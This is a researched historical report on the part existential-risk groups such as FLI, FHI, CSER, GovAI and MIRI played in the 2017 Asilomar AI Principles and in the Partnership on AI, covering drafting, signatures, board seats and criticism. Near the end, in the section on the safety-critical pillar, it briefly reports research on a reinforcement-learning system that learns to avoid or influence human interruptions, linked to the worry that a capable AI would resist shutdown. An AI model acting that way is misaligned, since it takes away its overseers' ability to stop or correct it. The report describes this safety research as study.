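# How existential-risk organizations took part in AI principles and multistakeholder bodies, 2016–2020

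## The organizations, their concerns and the wave of AI principles

AI principles are non-binding statements of how people should develop or use artificial intelligence. Between 2016 and 2020, governments, companies, professional societies and non-profits published dozens of them, mostly short lists of values such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. A number of multistakeholder bodies also formed in the same period. These are forums where companies, governments, academics and civil society groups meet, usually without power to bind anyone.

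A few small organizations took part because they were concerned about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most other participants did not share this motive. These organizations thought that AI far more capable than that of the day might cause either outcome, and they wanted the new rules and institutions to take that possibility into account. The main ones were the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which developed within FHI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

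### Five organizations and their fates

MIRI is the oldest of these organizations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) quotes its aim as ensuring that "smarter-than-human artificial intelligence has a positive impact". Its researchers worked mainly on the mathematics of controlling such a system, not on policy. Longterm Wiki, a weak source because it is partly machine-written, puts MIRI's yearly spending at $5.4 million to $7.7 million between 2019 and 2023. MIRI scaled back its research ambitions while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022, then hired for communications and technical governance (MIRI, 2024). Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, had a goal of $6 million and raised, by MIRI's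 count, $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI now wants to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, which puts it far from the consensus texts of 2016–2020. Working out how to stop that development is a main part of its governance strategy (MIRI, 2025).

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. Sandberg (2024), an insider, warns that his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and AI was one interest among several. A chapter on AI in a book that Bostrom began in 2009 then grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and just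 before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff. FHI therefore peaked while governments were drafting most of their principles.

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), so much of the 2018 grant stayed unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. Sandberg also blames bureaucracy, though he concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. A former colleague who had dealt with the faculty for four years commented under Pablo (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a forum post announcing the report. He guessed that Bostrom's handling of the relationship was the main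 cause of the closure.

GovAI had left Oxford three years earlier. It says that Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded it in 2018; it succeeded a research group at Yale (2016) and FHI's Governance of AI Program (2017). GovAI explained in 2021 that Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and that the centre could not keep its Oxford status unless he did. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Both accounts could be true, since the 2021 notice also lists lower administrative overhead as an attraction of independence. One reader of the notice objected that a DeepMind employee would now co-lead research on how states should regulate AI companies, and was promised in reply that staff would recuse themselves where they had a clear conflict. By July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre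 for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker. It is now an independent non-profit led by Ben Garfinkel and focuses mainly on the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, they announced it before it had premises or long-term funding, and Price then approached FHI about joint applications. CSER lists AI among its research areas, alongside biological risks, environmental risks and the general problem of managing extreme technological risk. In November 2023 Cambridge brought CSER and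 two other centres together, according to the university's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. CSER remains a separate centre in 2026, directed by Sonja Amadae.

FLI was founded in 2014. Max Tegmark, a physicist, chairs it, and Tallinn has been on its board from the start. Soon after the founding, Elon Musk paid for its first grants in AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. FLI is now by far the richest of the five, and spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charities. Its wealth came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million, while BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, on a crypto exchange's news page, reports that the tokens sold for about $500 million. The BingX article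 also reports that Buterin no longer feels closely aligned with FLI, because its focus has moved from a broad agenda on existential risk towards cultural and political advocacy about AI. Because the gift came after 2020, FLI's present budget is a poor guide to its resources when it was drafting principles.

The five also shared money and people. Tallinn co-founded two of them and gave to FHI and MIRI as well. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in FLI's first grant round, in 2015. FLI later recommended $1 million for CSER and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, had already paid for a five-year director's post there. None of this is improper, but it means that when one of the five credits another with a success, the claim is not independent evidence.

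### Why existential risk led them to principles

FHI's researchers expressed the basic worry in two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If both are right, dangerous behaviour will be common unless designers take care to prevent it.

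Developing AI carefully takes time. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a winner-takes-all race between AI projects and showed how it could push developers to put speed ahead of caution. By 2017 FHI had concluded that a technical solution to safety might not be enough, because somebody still had to adopt it. Shared principles looked like an easy first step towards that. If developers and governments agreed early that safety came before speed, they might find it easier to hold back later.

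Another argument linked the problems of existing AI to the risks of future systems, which let these organizations sit on committees that cared mostly about bias and privacy. Tallinn made this argument to Kahn in 2020, when he explained why he had given cryptocurrency then worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a London company, for work on the risks of existing AI. He said that transparency and explainability are useful in medicine today and might also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people. The argument is convenient for lobbyists but hard to test, because the benefit it claims for a principle about loan decisions would appear only if much more powerful systems arrived. Sandberg notes that expert surveys show little agreement on when that might happen.

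### Allied bodies

Several other organizations shared staff, funders or aims with the existential-risk groups but had a wider remit. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in Cambridge in 2016. The University of Cambridge describes it as a collaboration with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California at Berkeley, with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Musk and Tallinn were among the early backers of OpenAI, the San Francisco AI company. The Future Society, a non-profit that started at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2014, advises governments on AI policy.

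Counting the successes of CFI and OpenAI with those of the five organizations would overstate the result. CFI's researchers study justice, discrimination and wellbeing as well as the long-term future, so a fairness clause won by one of them may not help people worried about extinction. OpenAI had, or would soon have, products to sell, so it had its own stake in what the texts allowed.

People moved between the groups, so their contributions are hard to separate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran FHI's administration, became CSER's founding executive director, and later led a programme at CFI; GovAI lists him on its board. The fairest rule is to credit a contribution to the institution under whose name the person made it, and to mention the person's other ties.

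### Why so many principles, and why so few bind

Machine learning had improved quickly since about 2012, and by 2016 companies were putting it into search, hiring, policing and cars. The public soon became alarmed. In 2016 journalists reported racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal and a staff revolt at Google over military work followed in 2018. Few countries had laws written for AI. Companies wanted to reassure customers and employees, and perhaps to forestall regulation. Governments wanted to look prepared while they were still learning about the technology. Professional societies had long written codes of conduct and began writing them for AI. Principles suited all three because they were quick to write and committed their signatories to little, and once a few sets existed, a ministry or company without one looked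 negligent.

That also explains why almost none of them are binding. A company, a university or an engineers' society cannot legislate, and the bodies that could, or whose members could, mostly chose not to. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mainly rich countries, issued a recommendation, which carries political weight but no legal force, and the European Commission's experts wrote voluntary guidelines. Texts that dozens of parties must accept tend towards wording nobody can object to, and few named an inspector or a penalty. Critics called the exercise ethics washing, the use of ethics talk to delay or replace binding rules. But the lack of legal force also gave groups with a few dozen staff at most a chance to take part, because governments let outsiders help draft a recommendation far more readily than a statute.

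The main documents and bodies appeared in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | The White House science office asks the public for comments on AI |
| September 2016 | Large technology companies found the Partnership on AI, a non-profit meant to work out good practice |
| December 2016 | The IEEE, an engineers' professional association, publishes the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* |
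| January 2017 | FLI's conference at Asilomar, California, produces 23 principles |
| 2017 | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC create a joint committee on AI |
| April 2018 | A committee of the UK House of Lords reports on AI |
| June 2018 | The European Commission appoints its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), with 52 members |
| 2018–2019 | An OECD expert group, AIGO, scopes a set of principles |
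| April 2019 | AI HLEG publishes its ethics guidelines |
| May 2019 | OECD governments adopt the OECD AI Principles; Chinese institutions issue the Beijing AI Principles |
| June 2020 | The UN Secretary-General publishes his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, with a proposed advisory body on AI |

### Routes of entry and a test of influence

The existential-risk organizations took part in seven ways. FLI invited researchers to its own conferences and had them draft principles. Organizations also joined bodies that others had founded, such as the Partnership on AI. Some people sat on technical standards committees, and some sent written evidence to parliaments and ministries. The European Commission and the OECD appointed individuals as experts. FLI also helped to lead a process at the United Nations, where the Secretary-General named it "civil society co-champion for AI" in 2021, according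 to Bello (2026) in *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*. The organizations engaged with Chinese institutions through bilateral academic work.

These routes trade control over a text against its authority. An organization that convenes a meeting can choose the guests and shape the text, but the text has only the standing of the people who sign it. An appointed expert may help write something that governments adopt, but shares the editing with fifty others. The routes also differ in what they leave on the public record. Parliaments publish the evidence they receive, whereas standards committees do much of their drafting in private, so a contribution there may leave no public trace.

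Influence is easy to claim, and the people best placed to describe it are usually those who claim it. Four steps help to sort the claims:

1. Presence: the group signed, joined, attended or held a seat.
2. Recorded input: a submission, a minute or a published comment shows what it asked for.
3. Wording adopted: the final text contains what the group asked for, and a source other than the group traces the words to its input.
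4. Later consequence: somebody acted on the wording, in a law, a budget, a standard or a company's practice.

The third step is the hardest to establish. Nearly everyone in these forums asked for safety and transparency, so the presence of those words in a text is little evidence of who put them there. Long-term concerns are easier to trace, because few participants would have proposed a clause on AI that surpasses human abilities. The fourth step also needs care, because a government may have its own reasons for passing a law that resembles an earlier principle.

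Membership of a multistakeholder body is little evidence that an organization achieved anything there. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) joined the Partnership on AI in 2017, in the same intake as eBay and the online fashion retailer Zalando, and announced that it would concentrate on safety-critical AI. In his later memoir, Sandberg's summary of FHI's policy work in its peak years covers staff appearances before the UK parliament, Dafoe's presentation to a subcommittee of the European Parliament and Bostrom's invitation to the UN, but not the Partnership. Neither that omission nor the announcement is strong evidence of whether anything came of the membership.

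## The Asilomar principles of 2017

FLI drafted its own principles at the Beneficial AI 2017 conference and published them as the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The name comes from the conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering.

### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The meeting was the sequel to a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in 2015. In January of that year FLI also published an open letter, which made the modest argument that AI was progressing so quickly that researchers should now study how to make it robust and beneficial as well as more capable (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Yudkowsky, Bostrom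 and CSER's three founders, but also the three founders of DeepMind and Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers. In June a group of economists and business leaders published a letter on AI's economic effects, which FLI says was inspired by the Puerto Rico conference.

The letter committed its signatories only to the view that more research was worthwhile. It was socially useful to FLI because it listed people who worried about extinction alongside people who ran laboratories. FLI went back to many of them for its 2017 meeting. DeepMind's founders, Dietterich and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell all signed in 2015, and all have entries in the meeting's booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017).

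### How FLI drafted the list

The 2017 conference was held to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision and, if so, what it was. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the method most fully.

While planning the meeting, FLI collected views on how people should manage AI from existing reports on the technology's opportunities and threats. It combined overlapping views and simplified them into draft principles. It then surveyed the invitees, who suggested improvements and additional principles, and revised the draft heavily before the meeting. At Asilomar, between 5 and 8 January 2017, small groups discussed the draft and wrote detailed comments. They added several principles, improved others, and in some cases left several rival versions of the same one. FLI then polled all the participants on every version. At least 90% of them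 supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

FLI's account does not include how many candidate principles it started with, how many the groups added or which ones fell short of 90%, so readers cannot tell from it whether the participants rejected, for example, a blunter principle about human extinction. The page is dated 18 January 2017, but FLI must have revised it later, because FLI describes the principles there as having become one of the most influential sets of their kind.

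Some evidence of the bargaining over the wording remains. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, signed the principle on value alignment (the idea that an AI system's goals should match human values). But she said she would have made it more general, because people who work closely with a machine also need to trust its values. The published text covers only "highly autonomous" systems. Other principles say that AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible" and that uses of personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty. These qualifiers look like concessions to objectors, though this is a guess without the drafts.

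The 90% rule required broad agreement on each principle, but it does not show that any participant agreed with all 23. About 150 people took part, according to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director was among them. If all of them voted, a principle could pass with up to 15 objections. The objectors could differ from one principle to the next, so if ten principles each had 15 different objectors, every participant would have objected to one. The rule also favoured mild wording, because a less contentious version of a principle had a better chance of reaching 90%.

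FLI published the list that same month. Its page with the principles is dated 11 August 2017, but they must have appeared earlier, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures on 31 January.

### The longer-term principles

The 23 principles fall into three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called longer-term issues. The last five deal with the long-term concerns of the existential-risk organizations. The table summarises them from FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

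| Principle | Content | Wording that left room for sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability caution | Avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do | "There being no consensus" |
| 20. Importance | Plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its possible effect on the history of life | "could represent a profound change" |
| 21. Risks | Plan for and reduce the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones | "commensurate with their expected impact" |
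| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Put strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves | Covers only designs that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity" |
| 23. Common good | Develop superintelligence only for widely shared ethical ideals and for all humanity, not for one state or organization | No claim that anyone can build it, or when |

A reader who thought superintelligence was centuries away, or impossible, could accept all five principles, because none of them is a prediction. For example, one calls for strict controls on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself, the better version redesigns itself again, and so on. Someone who thinks this will never happen gives up nothing by agreeing to the controls.

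Principle 21 uses the same device in a more mathematical form. Expected impact is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. A one-in-a-million chance of killing the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 comes to 7,500 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-hundred chance comes to 75 million. The principle does not specify the probability, so Bostrom could read it as requiring a very large research effort, while someone who put the probability at zero could accept it without taking any action.

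Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed despite his doubts, which he explained to FLI. He agreed with principle 19 as written because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. "Yet this principle bothers me", he added, because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this distracted from likelier problems, and he worried more about job losses and terrorists programming an AI to kill than about a system deciding to kill on its own. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and an adviser to MIRI, endorsed the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that cryptographers plan for the worst case by default, so people working on AI safety should assume that AI will become maximally capable.

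Weld had a point about the slant. Principle 19 is a warning against assuming that AI will hit a ceiling, with no matching warning against assuming that it won't. In a Chinese version hosted by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the warning is instead against setting the assumed upper limit too high, which nearly reverses the meaning.

The wording did its job. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

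 is a web guide to such letters, and its compilers count Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and a sceptic of existential risk, among those who agreed to the principles.

Only three of the 23 principles use "must" rather than "should", and two of them, numbers 21 and 22, are also the principles with the most conditions attached. Some of the existential-risk organizations' concerns also appear in the other two groups of principles, without a longer-term label. Under principle 5, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled as a race. All three have entries in the participant booklet, but no record shows that any of them proposed the principle.

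### Who was in the room

The booklet has entries for 149 people. FLI apparently wrote it before the meeting, since it lists one researcher who "will be" at OpenAI from January 2017. It is therefore good evidence of whom FLI invited but weaker evidence of who came. CSER confirmed that all three of its founders spoke or sat on panels, and that people from FHI and CFI attended.

By a count of the entries, 27 of the 149 people listed (18%) had founded FLI, CSER, FHI or MIRI, held a post at one of them, or were research associates there. If they had all attended and voted, they could have blocked any principle, though so could any other 16 people. The list also included people who funded this work, such as Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Vitalik Buterin, who made a large gift to FLI four years later.

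Leaders of the laboratories attended. The booklet lists Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk of OpenAI. It also lists LeCun, Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company. No other route brought as many senior people from industry to a meeting run by the existential-risk organizations.

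FLI also invited some people with very different priorities. Anthony Romero ran the American Civil Liberties Union, and Stephen Goose ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google both worked on the social effects of AI already in use. Rossi told Conn (2017), in *Francesca Rossi Interview*, that the mix of disciplines made the conference great, though Conn worked for FLI and Rossi advised it.

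The gaps are easier to see by occupation and place than by discipline. The booklet has no trade unionist, no elected politician and nobody with a post at an African institution, and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo is one of very few people in it who worked in Asia. *Getting democracy wrong*, by two Canadian academics (Blue and Hogan, 2024), names several absent scholars of AI's present harms, including Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Safiya Noble, none of whom is in the booklet. But the paper is wrong to put attendance at over 1,000 and to list Whittaker, for whom FLI had an entry, as absent.

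The absences may have affected the text. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Asilomar AI Principles* summarizes the list as covering unfair bias and discrimination, but neither "bias" nor "discrimination" appears in the 23 principles. Reports of racial bias in American court software had appeared only a year earlier. The nearest principle, on judicial transparency, calls for explanations that a competent human authority can audit, not for fair outcomes.

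### Signatures

FLI opened the list to the public as an open letter, and its page now has a total of 5,720 signatures. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, has the same total in two parts:

| Type of signatory | Older count on FLI's page | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics researchers | 1,200 | 1,797 |
| Others | 2,342 | 3,923 |
| Total | 3,542 | 5,720 |

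Researchers made up about a third of the signatories in both counts. More than a quarter of all the signatures arrived in the first month, and the list grew slowly after that. The signatories outside research included Romero, the Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven, and the British technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub.

The signatories were individuals, so a laboratory took on no duty when its head signed. FLI set up no procedure for checking whether anyone kept to the principles. The number of signatures is better evidence that the text offended few people than that it changed what the signatories did.

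### What came of the principles

California gave the principles their most official endorsement. In 2018 its legislature adopted a concurrent resolution supporting them, ACR 215. A second resolution, ACR 96 of 2023, reproduces the full list, including the longer-term group, in its introduced version, which is published by LegiScan, a service that tracks American bills. The legislators copied FLI's wording and named FLI as the source, which makes this about as clear a case of documented influence as the period offers. But a concurrent resolution only states the legislature's opinion and creates no duty, budget or regulator. The principles therefore reached the third of the four steps, wording adopted, but not the fourth.

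Their effect on other sets of principles is harder to determine. In *Asilomar AI Principles*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the list as "broadly recognized as formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance. Blue and Hogan, who consider the principles harmful, agree that they helped set the agenda for later frameworks, and cite a 2020 survey of them from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. This agreement is some evidence of influence, but both sides have a reason to rate the list's importance highly, and its early date doesn't show that later frameworks copied it.

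The best-documented later citation of the principles is in FLI's own open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blue and Hogan note that the letter was based partly on principle 20. In it, FLI said that advanced AI called for commensurate planning and that this planning was not happening. FLI was now judging laboratory heads by a principle they had readily accepted in 2017. Few of them were persuaded, and Altman and Hassabis did not sign the letter, although more than 30,000 other people did. FLI has since gone well beyond principle 23, which would permit superintelligence under conditions. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

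The Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to Puerto Rico in 2019 for a meeting called Beneficial AGI, after artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The name reflected a narrower interest in the long term. FLI's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists people from CSER, FHI, MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, as the 2017 booklet did. Allan Dafoe, listed under Yale and FHI in 2017, was now director of GovAI. The new names include Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, and two researchers from the Chinese company Tencent. The FLI employees in the 2017 booklet mostly handled media, writing and projects. By 2019 FLI had an AI policy specialist, Jessica Cussins, and worked with Jared Brown, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, on influencing American policymakers. The meeting did not produce a second list of principles,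 which FLI needed less now that governments had begun to write their own.

### An invited group writing for everyone

Blue and Hogan mainly object to how the principles were made. FLI chose the guests, the guests chose the principles, and the public could read the result but had no part in setting the agenda. They trace this method to the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, agreed on containment rules for genetically modified organisms. Admirers treat that meeting as a model of responsible science. Blue and Hogan side with its critics, who think it let the people who stood to gain from a technology decide which questions about it were legitimate, leaving the public and regulators to react.

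FLI's meeting also compares poorly with the 1975 one in other ways. In 1975 most of the scientists worked for public institutions, while many of the leading figures at Asilomar in 2017 worked for companies with products to sell. The biologist Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 meeting, later warned that this kind of self-governance would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. According to Quartz, he estimated that about 15% of the 1975 participants came from the media, which let the public follow the proceedings. FLI did post its schedule and videos of its talks. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the biologists' rules into guidelines for the research it funded, but FLI's list had no equivalent backing.

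Part of the difference between the 1975 and 2017 meetings was their subject. Berg thought the 1975 meeting worked because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could deal with, whereas FLI's list ranges from privacy to superintelligence. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the 2017 meeting, told Gizmodo that the participants were setting standards in a field with "no cohesive identity", which made the work much harder. He still defended the attempt, because he thought the alternative was to let a market driven mainly by efficiency and profit steer the research.

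Critics with quite different politics have made a similar complaint. An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2021), an American commentary site, objects that the principles concentrate power in an educated expert class. It also questions which human values AI should be aligned with, and who selects them. FLI's text does not answer these questions, and probably could not have, since it needed 90% approval from such a mixed group. Rossi conceded as much when she said that it takes a lot of discussion to understand those values.

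The Future of Life Institute does not seem to have answered these critics directly. Its general defence is that meetings of experts from industry and academia around the world can improve common understanding and "improve our collective future". It invited the public to debate the principles online in *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where it welcomed polite disagreement. Alongside this discussion, it published interviews with 15 researchers, three of whom are not in the booklet.

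The defence works better for some principles than for others. Experts in machine learning know more than the public about how a self-improving system might fail, but they have no special authority on how a society should share the wealth that AI produces, which is the subject of principle 15. The online debate opened after the vote. The public could comment on the 23 principles or sign them, but FLI offered no way to amend them.

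## Membership of the Partnership on AI

Companies decided who could take part in the Partnership on AI (PAI) and set its rules, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had done at Asilomar. Existential-risk organizations joined PAI by invitation. Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, with its subsidiary DeepMind, announced the new non-profit in New York on 28 September 2016. In their press release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), they promised to invite academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics onto PAI's board. Apple joined in January 2017 and also counts as a founder.

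PAI's leaders were already in touch with FLI. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-chaired it, and its other leaders included Yann LeCun of Facebook and FLI's adviser Francesca Rossi of IBM. FLI also invited Suleyman, LeCun and Rossi to Asilomar. In *Partnership on AI*, Conn (2016) welcomed the new body on FLI's website the day after the announcement.

### Money, board and the limits of membership

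The founders pledged an undisclosed sum for several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Other companies that join pay a yearly contribution. The Partnership on AI (PAI) treats its main corporate funding as general support, so a company cannot tie the money to a project. This prevents the crudest interference, though a company that disliked PAI's work could still stop paying. Foundations also contribute. An earlier list of PAI's funders had six, including Ford, MacArthur and Sloan, but not Open Philanthropy, which had paid for much of the growth of the Future of Humanity Institute.

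PAI's bylaws require as many directors from non-profits as from companies. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* lists the twelve directors of January 2017:

| Company directors | Independent directors |
|---|---|
| Greg Corrado (Google/DeepMind) | Dario Amodei (OpenAI) |
| Tom Gruber (Apple) | Subbarao Kambhampati (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) |
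| Ralf Herbrich (Amazon) | Deirdre Mulligan (University of California, Berkeley) |
| Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) | Carol Rose (American Civil Liberties Union) |
| Yann LeCun (Facebook) | Eric Sears (MacArthur Foundation) |
| Francesca Rossi (IBM) | Jason Furman (Peterson Institute for International Economics) |

None of the twelve represented an existential-risk organization. Amodei came closest, because he worked on AI safety at OpenAI and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on research problems in preventing AI accidents. He counted as an independent member because OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, although it was building AI, like DeepMind.

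The directors approve PAI's overall research strategy and decide who may join. They do not decide what a particular project concludes. This rule is meant to stop companies from suppressing findings that hurt their profits. Ordinary members, which PAI calls partners, have less power. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* states that they contribute to PAI's work but "never individually dictate" it. In practice, a partner named a representative, who could attend meetings and join working groups.

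This arrangement limited the influence of both Amazon and FHI over PAI. A partner that wanted a report on the loss of human control over AI had to persuade PAI's staff to write one, and could not force a vote as a guest at Asilomar could. The companies could not rewrite reports either, but they held half the seats on the board that approved the research strategy, so a topic could be dropped from the agenda without anyone interfering with a finding.

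The Partnership on AI (PAI) describes four goals in its *Frequently Asked Questions*: developing best practice, improving public understanding, providing a place for discussion, and encouraging socially useful applications. PAI says it is not a lobbying organization, though it is willing to advise policymakers.

### Who joined and when

FHI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) joined on 16 May 2017, when the Partnership on AI admitted eight companies and fourteen non-profits. CFI's representative was its director, Stephen Cave. FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, joined on 17 October 2017 in a group of 21 that raised the number of partners from 32 to 53. The Partnership announced the group along with its first executive director, Terah Lyons, a former White House adviser on technology policy. The existential-risk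 organizations and their allies were a small minority from the start.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were in neither group. They were also not among the 18 organizations that joined in August 2018 or the ten admitted that November (Partnership on AI, 2018). HCRI (2018), a robotics initiative at Brown University that joined in August, lists all 18. Baidu, the first Chinese member, joined between these two rounds.

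A later, undated list on the Partnership on AI's old website includes FHI, FLI, CHAI, CFI and OpenAI but not CSER or MIRI. It must be from May 2019 or later, because it includes the Berggruen Institute, which joined that month. The list is incomplete, since Google and Facebook are missing too. But CSER and MIRI are also absent from the four groups of new members, so they probably never joined.

| Organization | Joined | Latest evidence of membership |
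|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By May 2017, with a board seat from January 2017 | List of May 2019 or later |
| FHI | 16 May 2017 | List of May 2019 or later; FHI closed in April 2024 |
| CFI | 16 May 2017 | September 2026 |
| FLI | 17 October 2017 | List of May 2019 or later |
| CHAI | 17 October 2017 | September 2025 |
| CSER | No record of joining | None |
| MIRI | No record of joining | None |

CFI's latest date comes from the Partnership on AI's directory of British partners, and CHAI's from the Partnership's directory of academic partners. FLI was a member for at least a year and a half, but the Partnership's entry for it, *Future of Life Institute*, is undated and so doesn't show how long FLI stayed.

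MIRI may have had little reason to join a body for best practice, since its researchers worked on mathematics and published little about commercial products. CSER may not have needed to join, because it could hear about PAI through CFI, which was also in Cambridge and shared some of its people. Both explanations are guesses.

The organizations that joined described their hopes in general terms. Bostrom was pleased to be "expanding our industry and nonprofit collaborations on AI safety". Cave hoped membership would bring CFI new allies, and told the University of Cambridge that managing the effects of AI needed a broad coalition. Neither named a rule or practice he wanted PAI to adopt.

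### The safety-critical pillar

PAI organized its work around seven themes, which it called pillars. According to Data & Society (2017), a New York research institute that joined PAI alongside FHI, these were safety-critical AI; fairness, transparency and accountability; cooperation between people and machines; AI's effects on jobs and the economy; its wider influence on society; socially useful applications; and special projects.

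In Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017), the reporter Benjamin Romano noticed that several pillars were close to the Asilomar principles. The overlap covers the least distinctive parts of FLI's list, such as safety, transparency and the effects on work. The five longer-term principles, on subjects such as self-improving systems and superintelligence, have no equivalent among the pillars. Romano also wondered how much influence the non-profits would have when a recommendation hurt the companies' business.

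FHI chose PAI's safety-critical pillar, which PAI described as making sure that AI tools used to supplement or replace human decisions are trustworthy, do no harm, and respect the moral views and wishes of the people they affect. That definition covers a program that reads X-rays and would also cover a superintelligence, so FHI could work on its own concerns without asking PAI to endorse them.

FHI had already worked with DeepMind on safety in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If a person keeps stopping a robot just before it does something dangerous, and each stop costs the robot some reward, the robot may learn to avoid the person. Oxford Martin School's *FHI joins leading tech firms in AI safety mission* (2017) mentions joint papers on how to design systems that do not learn to avoid or influence such interruptions.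 The robot's behavior is a small, testable version of the worry that a very capable system would resist being switched off.

PAI announced its working groups in May 2017, along with plans for a fellowship for people from non-profits, a prize for the best paper and a series of "grand challenges". In October its partners met in Berlin to choose research themes. The groups on safety-critical AI, on fairness and on labour began in 2018, according to *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's timeline of its first ten years. New members chose which groups to join. G3ict (2018), an organization that promotes accessible technology, joined the groups on fairness and on labour but not the one on safety-critical AI.

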